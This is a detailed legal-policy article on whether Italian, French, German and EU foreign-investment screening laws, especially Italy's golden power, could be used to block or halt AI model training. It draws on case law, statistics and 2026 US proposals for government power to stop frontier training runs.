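# Investment screening in Italy, France, Germany and other EU states as a means of halting AI development

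## What investment screening does and what halting AI development would mean

Investment screening is government review of a planned or completed investment for risks to security or public order. Typically, a foreign company agrees to buy a firm that makes something sensitive, such as military radios or power grid software, and officials examine the buyer before the sale may close. They approve most deals, some with conditions, and occasionally block a sale or order the parties to reverse it. Most EU member states have a screening law, and EU rules list artificial intelligence among the technologies that screening authorities may consider.

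Investment screening laws developed around changes of ownership, but a firm with enough money and computers can train an AI model without selling shares. No EU state is known to have used its screening powers to stop such a firm. The laws differ, however, and Italy's covers more than acquisitions. Under the "golden power", the set of special powers in Decree-Law 21 of 2012, the Italian government can also veto certain decisions that a strategic company makes about its own affairs.

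### How a screening case runs

A case normally opens with a notification, a filing in which the buyer, the target company or both describe the deal to the government. They must file when there is a trigger, an event that gives the government jurisdiction, such as a merger or a share purchase above a set percentage. In 2025 the Italian authorities received 903 notifications and found that 443 of them fell outside the law, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's *Relazione annuale alle Camere in materia di poteri speciali sugli assetti societari* (2026), the prime minister's office's annual report to parliament. Zaottini (2023), in *Golden Power*, a study for the Italian Senate, suspected that many companies file as a precaution, because the law's definitions are so broad that they cannot tell when they have to file, and the penalties for failing to do so are significant. Since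 2022 companies have been able to ask in advance whether the law applies to a deal, and they made 178 such requests in 2025.

Officials then review the deal. In Italy, a coordination group made up of the ministries and the national cybersecurity agency does this, and one ministry leads each review and proposes the outcome. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026), the European Union's new common screening framework, will require every member state to finish an initial review within 45 calendar days of a complete filing, followed by an in-depth investigation if the case needs one.

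Most deals that fall under the law are approved without conditions. The Italian coordination group cleared 404 notifications in 2025, 78 of them reorganisations inside a single corporate group. In 29 cases the government attached conditions, which are duties that come with the approval (*condizione* or *prescrizione* in Italian law). According to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri, conditions usually aim to secure supplies, continue strategic activities, and protect sensitive information, intellectual property and the company's research. Most of these aims serve to keep an activity running and in the country rather than to shut it down.

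Governments rarely prohibit investments. The Italian government opposed two of the 903 notified deals. EU-wide figures are older but similar. Zaottini reports that of the cases member states decided in 2021, they approved 73 percent without conditions and 23 percent with conditions, and blocked 1 percent. When a government prohibits a deal, the target company stays with its current owners and continues its previous work.

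If the parties have already closed the deal, the government may order them to reverse it, mainly when nobody notified it of the deal. The Irish law firm Arthur Cox (2026) notes that the new EU regulation requires every member state to have the power to call in such deals for review after closing, for at least 15 months and in some countries up to five years. In France, an acquisition made without the required authorisation is void, and the buyer risks fines and criminal penalties. In Italy, the usual sanctions are fines and the nullity of any resolution the company adopted in breach of its duties.

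### Who decides

In Italy, the coordination group can clear a deal itself if its members are unanimous and the parties don't object. Only the Council of Ministers, the Italian cabinet, can impose conditions or veto a deal, and the prime minister then issues its decision as a decree. In France, the minister for the economy can authorise the purchase, with or without conditions, or refuse it. In Germany, the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs conducts the review, but it needs the consent of the whole federal government to prohibit a deal under the general procedure, which covers sectors other than defence.

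The European Commission cannot veto a foreign investment. Since October 2020, it has been able to issue an opinion on one, and other member states have been able to comment, but the government of the country where the investment takes place need only give these views due consideration. The new European Union regulation tightens this cooperation but still leaves each state solely responsible for its national security. This limits screening as a means of halting AI development, because an Italian order governs only what happens in Italy. If the same corporate group moves the work to Spain, the Spanish government makes any screening decision there.

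### From golden share to golden power

Italy's present law replaced the golden share, a special share or statutory right that gave a state lasting control rights in a privatised company. Under rules from 1994 and 2004, the articles of association of strategic companies let the Italian state, as a shareholder, oppose any purchase of 5 percent or more of the capital, or any pact among shareholders who together held that much, if it threatened the state's "vital interests". The European Commission objected that this disproportionately burdened investors from other member states, and the Court of Justice ruled against Italy. Decree-Law 21 of 2012 replaced the system with the "golden power", and the Commission closed its case on 15 February 2017. Zaottini describes the change as a shift from control over the ownership of formerly public companies to powers over every company of strategic importance.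 The change matters for AI because the golden power, unlike the golden share, can cover a start-up that the state never owned, provided the start-up holds a strategic asset, meaning a business, technology, contract or facility that the law lists as important to security.

### The 2026 proposal for a power to block training

An explicit government power to stop the training of an AI model became a prominent proposal in the United States in November 2026. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement, and a managed pace for the industry as a whole. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The blocking power belongs to the principle on testing.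 In the passage that Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes from the essay, the government could "block both commercial model releases and internal frontier training/deployments" if they posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and a defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions. ("Frontier" here means the most capable models of the day.)

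This went further than Anthropic's position of five months earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework Anthropic published in June called for authority to block or delay deployments. The power would apply case by case, and Amodei does not want a general halt, which the essay calls "both infeasible and undesirable". David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" because, he argued, its fixed costs would suit large laboratories and crush makers of small custom models. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) pointed out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on the subject, no new law had followed.

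A proposal to the US Congress has no force in Europe, but European ministers may already hold similar powers under investment screening laws. These laws allow a minister or cabinet to intervene in a single private company on security grounds within weeks.

### The acts that make up AI development

"AI development" covers several acts, and a state that wants to halt it has to choose which of them to stop. Three terms help distinguish them. Compute means the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run models. A training run is the computation by which a company produces a model from data. Model weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

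| Act | What happens | Who is on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a budget | Directors or managers commit money to a project | Nobody, unless new investors supply the money |
| Buying compute | The firm buys chips or rents data-centre capacity | A chip seller or cloud provider |
| Starting or continuing a training run | Engineers launch the computation or let it go on | Nobody, if the firm owns the machines |
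| Using a model internally | Staff put the model to work, for instance on research into its successor | Nobody |
| Releasing a model | The firm sells access or publishes the weights | Customers or the general public |
| Sending weights abroad | The firm copies the weights to another country | A buyer or licensee, or merely another office of the same group |

Sending model weights abroad comes closest to a transaction, at least when a foreign company pays for them and so acquires a valuable technology. If the firm only copies the weights to its own data centre in another country, there is no buyer to screen. Export controls, a separate body of law under which governments license exports of sensitive goods and technology, may fit that case better.

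When an AI firm buys compute, it is the acquirer, and nobody gains a say over it. A possible exception is a cloud provider that takes a small stake in a laboratory and also rents it all its machines. Such a provider might count as more than a passive investor, because the recitals of the new European Union regulation list contracts, including the leverage that comes from supplying a company, among the ways a foreign investor can gain effective participation in its management. Italy already reviews purchases themselves in one field, 5G equipment and services, for which telecom operators filed 26 annual plans or updates to them in 2025.

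A laboratory's budget decision is closer to the company resolutions that Italy can review than to a share purchase. Share purchases made up 57 percent of Italian notifications in 2025. Resolutions made up roughly 17 percent, the share left after also subtracting reorganisations within groups, 5G plans and a residual category. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri gives as examples of resolutions the sale of a business unit, a merger or demerger, a capital increase, and a change to the articles of association or the corporate purpose. Issuing new shares to pay for a training run would be a capital increase, but a board's decision to spend cash the laboratory already has does not appear to fit any of these examples.

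Training is the part of AI development that least resembles a transaction. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large phase of a training run, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve the model's alignment. The delay involved no purchase or sale. Starting early would also have given a screening authority no share purchase to examine and no outside investor to question. The same goes for internal use. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors, but it can shorten or drop that period without anyone's approval.

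Stopping one act may not stop the others. If a government forbids a release, the firm can still run the model internally. If the government interrupts a training run, the firm normally keeps saved copies of the half-trained model and can resume from them once the order lapses. A bill in the US House of Representatives reflects this. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, it would require the companies it covers to maintain separate technical means to stop a model's operations, cut off users and shut down fully.

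### Four questions for any power

Whether a given screening power could stop one of these acts depends on four things:

1. Is the firm covered?
2. Is there a trigger?
3. Is there a qualifying threat?
4. Can the available order stop the activity?

Whether a screening law covers a firm depends on what the firm does or owns. These laws rely mainly on lists of sectors and technologies, sometimes with a size threshold. American proposals for AI tend to define coverage by scale. Anthropic's June framework, for example, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. In Italy in 2025, artificial intelligence was the sector concerned in only 3.5 percent of the screening notifications that involved strategic assets.

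A covered firm can operate without doing anything that triggers a review, and courts may read the triggers narrowly. In December 2025 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, considered a pledge of shares as security for a loan. According to White & Case's *An introduction to the Italian Golden Power Law* (2026), the result is that, outside defence, the owner of shares in a strategic company need not notify a pledge if the voting, administrative and economic rights stay with the owner until a default and any enforcement then goes through golden power review. A purely internal engineering decision seems even less likely to trigger a review than a pledge, which is at least a step towards transferring shares.

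EU law requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and the question is whether the danger from AI training is of a kind that the law recognises. Governments ordinarily screen investments because of what a foreign owner might learn, move abroad or switch off. A government that wants to halt AI training may instead be worried about the model itself, which would be just as dangerous if local pension funds owned all the shares.

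Even where the first three answers are yes, the order has to apply to the activity the government wants to stop. Suppose a foreign fund wants to buy 30 percent of a European laboratory and the government blocks the purchase. The laboratory loses the fund's money, but if it has enough without it, the training run goes ahead as planned. To stop the run, the government would need to impose a condition that limits what the laboratory may train, veto the company's own decision, or issue an order addressed to the activity directly.

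## Which AI firms and assets the screening laws cover

Italy, France and Germany all name artificial intelligence in their screening rules, but cover it differently. The Italian list covers technologies that a company holds. The French list covers fields of research, but only if the company intends the results for a sensitive activity. The German list covers products, which it defines by the harm they could do. A laboratory that trains a general language model may therefore be covered in one country but not in another. From January 2028, a common EU minimum will narrow these differences, using definitions from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

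### The Italian list

Italy lists AI in Prime Ministerial Decree 179 of 18 December 2020, published in the official gazette on 30 December (DWF, *Sectors of national strategic relevance*). The Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei ministri* (2020) is a dossier on the draft that the government sent to parliament that June. According to the dossier, Article 9 of the draft covered "critical technologies for artificial intelligence" (*tecnologie critiche per l'intelligenza artificiale*) in the same entry as robotics, microprocessors and computing systems. Other entries covered machine learning, the analysis of large volumes of data, and systems for developing "critical or sensitive" software that simulates conversation with people, labelled "Chatbot". The draft also covered intellectual property rights in all these technologies.

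The government changed some details before it adopted the decree, such as adding a 250-employee minimum to the finance entry. But the sectors in its statistics for 2025 still largely follow the draft of Article 9.

None of the AI entries in the draft depends on a particular use, so general AI research can qualify, but only if it is "critical". Article 2 of the draft defined critical technologies as those essential to the vital functions of society, to health, safety and the economic and social well-being of the population, "as well as" (*nonché*) to technological progress. Lawyers could read "as well as" to mean that a technology must be essential both to society and to progress, which would probably exclude a laboratory whose model nobody depends on yet. They could also read it to mean that progress alone is enough, in which case a leading laboratory would qualify easily, possibly before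 it had any customers.

According to the Senato della Repubblica's account of the government's explanatory report on the draft, companies would not have to notify deals over assets that lacked this critical quality, and officials could not open a case over such assets on their own initiative. The report described the threshold as rather high and left doubtful cases for companies and officials to discuss.

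The draft's entries for AI set no minimum turnover or number of employees, so a start-up with twenty researchers could hold a strategic asset. In the energy and water sectors, by contrast, the draft had a catch-all entry for companies with at least €300 million in turnover and 250 employees.

An AI company may also fall under the law because of its data. The law firm Andersen explains in its 2026 guide *Golden Power* that the decree covers several kinds of personal data, including health data, biometric data and data gathered through cloud computing, if a company handles them on a scale essential to society. The decree presumes that scale once the data concern 300,000 people or organisations. A popular chatbot could pass that threshold within days, regardless of how officials viewed its underlying model. The decree also lists AI that serves innovation in financial services, which matters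 for some buyers under the rules on foreign investors described below.

A company can become strategic after foreign investors have bought into it. When the Chinese group Sinochem invested in the tyre maker Pirelli in 2015, Italian law did not class Pirelli as a holder of strategic assets. Pirelli then developed the "Cyber Tyre", a technology with possible sensitive applications, which according to Andersen gradually brought the company under the golden power. The same could happen to a software company that begins with harmless products and later trains powerful models.

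### How often Italian cases concern AI

About 16 of the 456 Italian notifications that involved strategic assets in 2025, or 3.5 percent, concerned AI. Robotics and sensors made up another 3.1 percent, big data 1.5 percent, semiconductors 1.1 percent and cloud computing 0.7 percent, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri. Some AI companies may be among the 7.7 percent that officials filed under data processing.

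Working in a listed sector is evidently not enough to make a company strategic. Article 2 of the golden power law covers AI along with energy, transport, communications and other civilian fields, and officials judged 413 of the 723 notifications under it to be outside the law. The law applied more often in defence, where it covered about 83 percent of notifications.

In 2023 the Italian government used its golden power to veto the sale of Tecnologia Intelligente, an Italian AI company, to Nebius, which then belonged to Yandex N.V., the Dutch-registered parent of Russia's largest search engine. The veto is the clearest sign that the golden power covers AI companies in practice as well as on paper, though the decision concerned the buyer rather than the company's AI development.

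### The French and German entries

France's Monetary and Financial Code lists the activities that make a company sensitive, and a ministerial order of 31 December 2019 adds a list of critical technologies. The order lists *intelligence artificielle* without defining it or setting a threshold of size or computing power. However, under the Code, research and development on a critical technology counts as sensitive only if the company intends it for one of the sensitive activities listed in the same article, such as defence, cryptography, energy and water supply, transport, communications networks and public health.

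The French test therefore depends partly on who a laboratory's customers are. A laboratory with a contract to supply the army or a hospital network plainly meets it. One that trains a general model with no particular user in mind could argue that it does not, though the minister could reply that a general model is meant for every activity, including sensitive ones.

The German entry is number 13 in section 55a of the Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, in the version that took effect in May 2021. It applies to companies that develop or manufacture goods, a term that in German trade law includes software and technology. The goods must use AI methods to solve concrete problems and must be able to optimise their own algorithms. They must also be usable for doing at least one of the following automatically:

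- carrying out cyberattacks
- imitating people in order to spread targeted disinformation
- analysing voice communications, or identifying people remotely by biometrics, for surveillance of a kind that could serve internal repression
- analysing data on people's movements, locations or communications for the same kind of surveillance

The AI entry in Germany's section 55a covers products according to what they could be used for, whatever the developer intended. In 2021 that suggested specialised tools, such as face recognition or hacking software. A modern language model can write malicious code and imitate a person's style, so a literal reading would cover most large models. A company could object that its finished model has fixed weights and cannot optimise its own algorithms without another training run. The ministry's answer would have limited effect, because section 55a mainly determines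 when a buyer must notify the ministry and wait. The ministry may also review the purchase of a German company outside the list if a buyer from outside the EU acquires at least 25 percent of the votes.

### Who counts as a foreign investor

Even when a company is on a list, most of these laws apply only to certain buyers. The rules differ on nationality, residence and the size of the stake.

| Law | Who counts as foreign | Stake that brings an AI company under review | EU and domestic buyers |
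|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | People and companies from outside the EU, and EU companies they control | Control, or 10 percent of votes or capital if the investment is worth at least €1 million | Covered if they take control, but only in sectors such as communications, health and finance |
| France | Foreign nationals and companies, French citizens living abroad, and French companies that any of these control | Control or purchase of a line of business; for investors from outside the European Economic Area also 25 percent of votes, or 10 percent in a listed company | Buyers from other EU states covered if they take control; French buyers not covered |
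| Germany | People and companies from outside the EU; the ordinance treats Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland like EU states | 20 percent of votes for AI companies on the list, 25 percent for others | EU buyers covered only in defence and related fields; German buyers not covered |
| Regulation (EU) 2026/1386 | Nationals of non-EU states, companies under non-EU law, and EU subsidiaries they control | Any stake that gives effective participation in management or control | Not covered |

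According to Andersen, an Italian decree of April 2020, early in the pandemic, extended review to buyers from other EU states who take control of a company. Since 2023, the permanent version of that rule has covered fewer sectors, including finance but not AI, though it now also applies to buyers resident in Italy. A German bank would probably not need approval to buy an Italian maker of general AI tools, but it might need approval to buy a company whose AI runs lending or insurance systems. Italy also reviews Italian buyers in the defence sector.

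These rules concern purchases of shares. Italy's power over company resolutions has its own conditions, and there the company's own decision starts the procedure.

Whether an individual counts as a foreign investor depends on nationality under the EU regulation, and on both nationality and residence under French law. An American who has lived in Paris for twenty years is foreign under both, while a French citizen living in San Francisco is foreign only under French law.

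These rules do not cover purely domestic laboratories. If French founders and French funds own all of a French company, the minister has no foreign investment to examine. The same is true of a German company with German owners.

### The EU minimum from 2028

The regulation that the European Union adopted in June 2026 obliges every member state to require prior authorisation when a foreign investor buys into a company that "conducts research in or develops" certain AI technologies. The 2019 regulation only lets governments take AI into account. The new obligation applies from 17 January 2028, and the new rules do not cover investments completed by then or cases under review on that date.

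According to Mondaq's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, 26 of the 27 member states already had a screening law in force, and Cyprus's was due to follow in April 2026. The common scope is a bigger change, because until now each state has chosen for itself which AI companies to cover.

Annex I defines the AI technologies. It begins with the AI Act's broad definition of an AI system and then narrows the field to technology and know-how used for either of the following:

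- **Point (a):** general-purpose AI models, or AI systems based on them, "suitable for the development of space or defence application".
- **Point (b):** general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, or AI systems based on them.

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other products. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the same figure Anthropic proposed for its American framework. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach are comparable.

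Point (a) is badly drafted, because the words about space and defence may qualify both the models and the systems, or only the systems. If they qualify both, a company that trains a modest general-purpose model comes within the minimum only if the model suits space or defence work. Mondaq, writing before the final text appeared, summarised the scope this way, as general-purpose AI with relevance to space or defence. The structure of the annex gives this reading some support, because if point (a) already included every general-purpose model, there would be little reason to list models with systemic risk separately in point (b). The argument isn't conclusive, since point (b) would still add systems based on those models. In any case, "suitable" is a low bar. A model that can summarise reports and write code is useful to an air force, even if its developer didn't intend it for military use.

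Point (b) is the most important provision here for frontier AI because it is not tied to space or defence and covers the largest general models whatever their purpose. It may also cover many small companies. Read literally, a start-up that builds a legal assistant on somebody else's systemic-risk model is developing an AI system based on such a model, so an American investor that wants real influence over the start-up would need authorisation. A company that only uses or resells such a system is not covered. The regulation includes companies that produce semiconductors or quantum technology, but for AI it mentions only research and development.

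The screening regulation probably covers a new laboratory halfway through its first training run, because the regulation expressly includes companies that conduct research, and the laboratory is researching the technology it hopes to sell. The laboratory might argue that it has no general-purpose model yet, since the AI Act's definition leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. No court has decided whether that argument would succeed.

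The minimum scope also covers parts of the compute supply chain. Annex I includes know-how for designing graphics processors, the chips on which companies train most models. Each state must assess cloud computing providers, and investments in those it finds critical need prior authorisation.

The Commission can by itself update the regulation's lists of EU programmes and of technologies relevant to risk assessments, but not Annex I, so changing the AI entry directly takes new legislation. The first formal evaluation is due by January 2031. However, the Commission can adjust the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, which would probably change which companies the screening regulation covers.

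Member states may go beyond the minimum by adding sectors or by screening new facilities. The regulation does not require prior authorisation for greenfield investments, in which a foreign company builds a data centre or opens a research office, for example, instead of buying an existing company. Italy already receives notifications of greenfield projects, which the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri counts in a mixed category that rose from 12 to 15 percent of notifications between 2024 and 2025.

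### Four kinds of AI company

**Mistral**, a Paris laboratory that trains general-purpose models, very likely meets the French test. Its partnership with the defence company Helsing, announced in February 2025, makes it hard to argue that its research has no sensitive use. After a funding round in September 2025, its largest shareholder was the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, with about 11 percent. ASML is a foreign investor under French law, but an EU company needs approval only when it takes control, which 11 percent alone does not give. An American fund would need approval if it crossed 25 percent of the votes. Under the EU regulation, the fund might need approval for a smaller stake if the stake came with a say in how Mistral is run.

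**Aleph Alpha**, in Heidelberg, sells language-model software to companies and public authorities. The German AI entry covers it if its products could automatically carry out one of the listed kinds of misuse, whoever its customers are. The general review already covers any buyer from outside the EU that acquires 25 percent, so the entry matters mostly for stakes between 20 and 25 percent and for the duty to notify.

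If Mistral bought Aleph Alpha, the EU regulation would treat the deal as foreign only if a non-EU person or company controlled Mistral. Small stakes held by several American funds would not make the deal foreign unless the funds controlled Mistral together.

**Domyn**, the Milan company formerly called iGenius, develops models for regulated industries, mainly finance. It fits two entries on the Italian list, the general one for AI and the one for AI in financial services. Under one possible reading of the decree, the finance entry also subjects EU and Italian buyers to review if they take control. Domyn would then be one of the few AI companies in these three countries whose sale to a domestic buyer might need government approval.

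The European subsidiary of an American laboratory is the hardest case. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Irish subsidiaries, which are EU companies under foreign control. From 2028, such a subsidiary would need authorisation to buy a European start-up that develops AI systems based on a systemic-risk model, just as its American parent would. It would not need authorisation to open a new office unless the host state had chosen to screen greenfield investments. Even then, a sales office would fall outside the AI entry, because the company in the host country must itself do research or development.

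If the subsidiary already exists and the parent sends it money for a training run, a government that wanted to review the run might rely on the regulation's definition of a foreign investment. The definition covers investments that aim "to establish or to maintain" lasting links with the company, and "maintain" could be read to include new capital from an existing owner. The recitals weaken this argument because they justify prior authorisation by the risks that arise when an investor *obtains* effective participation in a company, and here the parent has had full control from the start.

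## Which company decisions Italy can veto

The Italian government can oppose purchases of shares in strategic companies. It can also veto a strategic company's own "resolution, act or operation" if it changes the ownership, control or availability of a strategic asset or, outside defence, the asset's intended use. Training a model does not change who owns or controls anything, so the argument that Italy could veto a training run depends mostly on the words "intended use".

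Article 1 of Decree-Law 21 of 2012 covers defence and national security, and Article 2 covers civilian sectors, including AI. UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator*, a United Nations database, has an English translation of both articles as they stood in July 2024. Law 4 of 2026 has since amended Article 2, but according to Andersen the changes mainly concern finance, credit and insurance.

### Opposition to share purchases

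Under Article 1, the government can attach conditions to the purchase of shares in a company with strategic defence activities. It can oppose the purchase if the buyer would hold enough voting shares to compromise defence or national security. It can block private Italian investors as well as foreign ones, because only the Italian state, Italian public bodies and entities they control are exempt. In a listed company, buyers must notify the government once their stake passes 3 percent.

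Under Article 2, the government must first consider whether commitments from the buyer and the company would deal with the danger. It may oppose the purchase only in exceptional cases where they would not. If it does, the buyer loses its voting rights and has a year to sell the shares.

Companies submitted 1,081 operations for review in 2025, the first year above 1,000. Of these, 903 were full notifications and the rest were requests for an advance opinion. The government opposed two of them, both share purchases, and vetoed no company resolutions. In August it stopped the sale of 70 percent of Tekne, which makes military vehicles and electronics, to a Luxembourg company that the American firm Nuburu was going to take over. In December it stopped Xingr Holdings of Singapore from buying 45 percent of Exsemicon, which makes electronic circuit boards.

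In the Exsemicon decision, officials rejected conditions partly because they would have been hard to monitor, according to the Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri. A government could make the same objection to a condition on what an AI laboratory may train, since outsiders cannot easily tell what a cluster of machines is computing.

### The veto over company decisions

Article 1 gives the government a veto over decisions by the shareholders' meeting or the board of a strategic defence company, if they change the ownership, control or availability of its strategic assets. ("Availability", *disponibilità* in Italian, roughly means the power to use an asset or dispose of it.) The article names these examples:

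- a merger or demerger
- the transfer of the business, a branch of it or a subsidiary
- moving the registered office abroad
- a change of corporate purpose, which is the statement in the articles of association of what the company does
- the dissolution of the company
- changes to certain clauses that cap a single shareholder's votes or stake
- transferring rights over tangible or intangible assets, including rights of use, pledging the assets as security, or accepting restrictions on their use

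Article 2 repeats most of this list but treats two groups of assets differently. Paragraph 2 covers networks and other assets in energy, transport and communications. Paragraph 2-bis covers the technologies and data that the government listed in 2020, including AI.

| | Defence (Article 1) | Energy, transport, communications (Article 2, paragraph 2) | AI and other listed technologies (Article 2, paragraph 2-bis) |
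|---|---|---|---|
| Change of ownership, control or availability | Covered | Covered | Covered if it favours a party from outside the EU; in sectors such as health and finance, also if it favours an EU or Italian party |
| Merger or transfer of a business | Covered | Covered | Covered, with the same limits on who benefits |
| Moving the registered office | Covered if it moves abroad | Covered if it moves abroad | Covered if it moves outside the EU |
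| Change of corporate purpose, or dissolution | Covered | Covered | Covered, whoever is involved |
| Change of intended use | Not named | Covered | Covered, whoever is involved |
| Licence or other right of use | Named | Not named; covered if it changes control or availability | Not named; covered if it changes control or availability in favour of a party from outside the EU |

Italy's golden power covers some decisions by AI companies only when a foreign party is involved, and others whether or not one is. A laboratory with only Italian founders and funding can sell a subsidiary to another Italian company without notifying the government, unless it works in a sector such as health or finance. But it must notify the government if it changes the intended use of a strategic asset, which is one of the few cases in which the golden power covers a purely domestic laboratory.

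Decisions inside a corporate group are often exempt, but under Article 2 they are not if they concern assets covered by intellectual property rights in AI and involve someone from outside the EU. An Italian subsidiary that assigned its AI patents to its American parent would therefore have to notify the government. The same may be true of model weights, if intellectual property rights protect them.

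Founding a company can also trigger the duty to notify. A new company with strategic defence activities must always notify, while one in a civilian sector must do so if shareholders from outside the EU hold at least 10 percent. The articles on defence and civilian sectors do not mention buying chips or other equipment. Only Article 1-bis covers such purchases, so far only for 5G networks.

A company's decision has no effect while the government reviews it under Article 2, normally for up to 45 days. The government should impose conditions instead of a full veto wherever conditions are enough. If the company goes ahead in breach of these rules, the government can order it to restore the earlier situation at its own expense.

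The two articles also require different threats. Article 1 requires a threat of serious harm to the essential interests of defence and national security. For company decisions, Article 2 requires an exceptional situation that national and European sector-specific laws do not regulate and that seriously threatens the security and functioning of networks and facilities, or the continuity of supplies. That wording fits a gas pipeline better than a language model. Law 4 of 2026 added "economic and financial security" to the grounds for using the golden power, but in a clause that, in the 2024 text, applied only to share purchases.

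### The broad reading in the TIM case

In May 2018 the government fined TIM, Italy's former telephone monopoly, because it had not reported that the French media group Vivendi had acquired a dominant stake in it. TIM challenged the fine. On 23 May 2025 the regional administrative court for Lazio, which hears such cases at first instance, ruled against the company (judgment 9992/2025).

The court held that Article 2 covers every change in the management of strategic assets. A government lawyer could quote this in an AI case, since launching a large training run changes how a laboratory manages its machines. The judgment also gives some support to the view that a company may have to notify the government without having passed a resolution of its own, since TIM had not decided to sell anything.

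But the court's parenthetical explanation of "management" mentions only changes of ownership, control or availability. The case also involved what the court called a change of indirect control over TIM's networks. Vivendi had been able to elect two thirds of TIM's directors, three of whom held senior posts at Vivendi at the same time. It had also reshaped the executive committee and set the company's strategy. The court did not have to decide whether a company with stable owners must notify when it uses its assets in a new way.

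TIM appealed to the Council of State, which agreed to set an early hearing. The appeal was still pending on 30 June 2026, when the government sent its annual report to parliament.

### The strict reading in the Cedacri case

The Council of State interpreted Article 2 much more narrowly in the case about pledged shares. Cedacri, which runs computer systems for banks, had issued a bond and wanted to secure it by extending an existing pledge over its shares. The government had let the original pledge pass, but in July 2023 it imposed conditions on the extension. The Lazio court upheld the conditions in 2024. The Council of State reversed that ruling and annulled the government's decree in judgment 9619 of 5 December 2025 (Consiglio di Stato, 2025).

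Because the shareholder kept its voting rights, the pledge changed nothing for the time being. According to Andersen's summary, only a concrete and present change in a strategic asset counts, not one that might happen later. The judges added that the types of decision listed in the law must be interpreted strictly, mainly because a wide reading could bring Italy into conflict with European competition law and because the Italian constitution protects private enterprise unless a real public interest conflicts with it.

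The judges interpreted the trigger strictly, but they rejected a narrow reading of which companies are strategic. Cedacri's sector has a turnover threshold of €300 million, and they held that a company must count income from all its financial activities towards it, including ancillary ones.

For AI, the most useful sentence in the Cedacri judgment says that companies must notify decisions that change the ownership, control, availability "or use" (*o destinazione*) of strategic assets. The judges therefore accepted that a change of use alone can trigger the duty to notify. A government relying on this would still have to show a real and immediate change of use.

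The two judgments are consistent on their facts, because Vivendi actually had influence over TIM, while the creditors' influence over Cedacri was hypothetical. Where their wording differs, the Council of State's judgment carries more weight because it is the higher court and ruled later. The Lazio court itself accepted in a July 2025 ruling on the bank UniCredit that the power applies only to operations the law provides for.

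Some scholars would welcome the stricter approach. In *Il coordinamento europeo delle norme nazionali sugli investimenti esteri*, Bassan (2026) argues that repeated amendments have in effect turned the golden power into an implicit form of market supervision, beyond the objective scrutiny of independent authorities. A veto over what companies compute would extend that supervision much further.

### Decisions without a takeover

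The Italian government has used the golden power several times when no one was taking over an Italian company.

The veto of Manta Aircraft's joint venture comes closest to stopping a development project. Manta, a small Italian aircraft designer, planned to set up a company in China with Shenyang Aviation Industry Group. The Chinese side would have controlled the company and financed the work, up to the construction of two civil prototypes, and Manta would have supplied the technology. The government vetoed the plan on 29 October 2024, and the Lazio court upheld the veto in June 2025 (judgment 11160/2025).

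The judges described the case as technology leaving the EU rather than investment entering it, so Manta could not rely on the EU's screening regulation or on the free movement of capital. They also rejected the complaint that the law treats start-ups that have not begun operating the same way as large companies, because the danger comes from the project rather than the size of the firm. This reasoning would help a government act against a small AI laboratory before it had a product.

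Another part of the judgment would help the laboratory. Manta had argued that the golden power violates the constitutional freedom of enterprise. The court answered that the power only blocks individual acts that conflict with higher interests of the state and does not restrict a company's business in general. Manta could still develop its aircraft in Italy with other money. An order that stopped a laboratory from training any large model would be much harder to describe as blocking an individual act. Manta has appealed, and the Council of State had not ruled by the end of June 2026.

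Leonardo, Italy's largest defence company, had to notify the government of a planned licence that would let the European Union and the European Space Agency use its intellectual property in a security module known as PRS. In December 2025 the government allowed the licence under Article 1 but imposed conditions, because it saw possible risks in releasing the rights. If it attaches conditions to a licence for the EU, it could presumably do the same when an AI company with strategic defence work licenses its model to a customer. But the order would govern only the licence, so the company could continue training models.

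The Arca Defence case comes closer to screening the start of an industrial activity. Arca Defence Italy, a company set up by a Turkish group, notified the government that it would buy the business of Esplodenti Sabino and use it to manufacture medium-calibre artillery shells. Until then, Esplodenti Sabino had dismantled weapons and produced explosives for civilian use. In January 2026 the government imposed conditions to protect the company's know-how and keep the factory supplying Europe, not to limit what it made. Because Arca notified the purchase and the start of production together, the case does not settle whether the government could have intervened over production alone.

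In October 2025 the government also imposed conditions on a capital increase notified by Avio, which builds space rockets. The increase was worth about 40 percent of Avio's market value, and existing shareholders were entitled to buy the new shares first. An AI laboratory with strategic defence work could face the same review if it issued shares to pay for a training run. Under Article 2 the government could probably intervene only if an outside investor were involved, because issuing new shares to existing owners in proportion to their holdings does not change who controls the company.

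Italy also imposed conditions when a Hong Kong company founded a subsidiary, Changan Automobili Italia, even though the parent was not buying an existing Italian firm. An American laboratory that wanted to set up an Italian subsidiary for AI research would probably also have to notify the government.

In April 2026, the Italian government intervened at the tyre maker Pirelli in response to a change in relations between shareholders. Sinochem, one of the shareholders, had asked the board to move the Cyber Tyre technology into a separate company, and the board had refused. Sinochem and the Italian shareholder Camfin had also told the government that they would not renew their shareholders' agreement. According to Andersen, the government imposed conditions on two companies through which Sinochem holds its stake, although Sinochem was not buying more shares.

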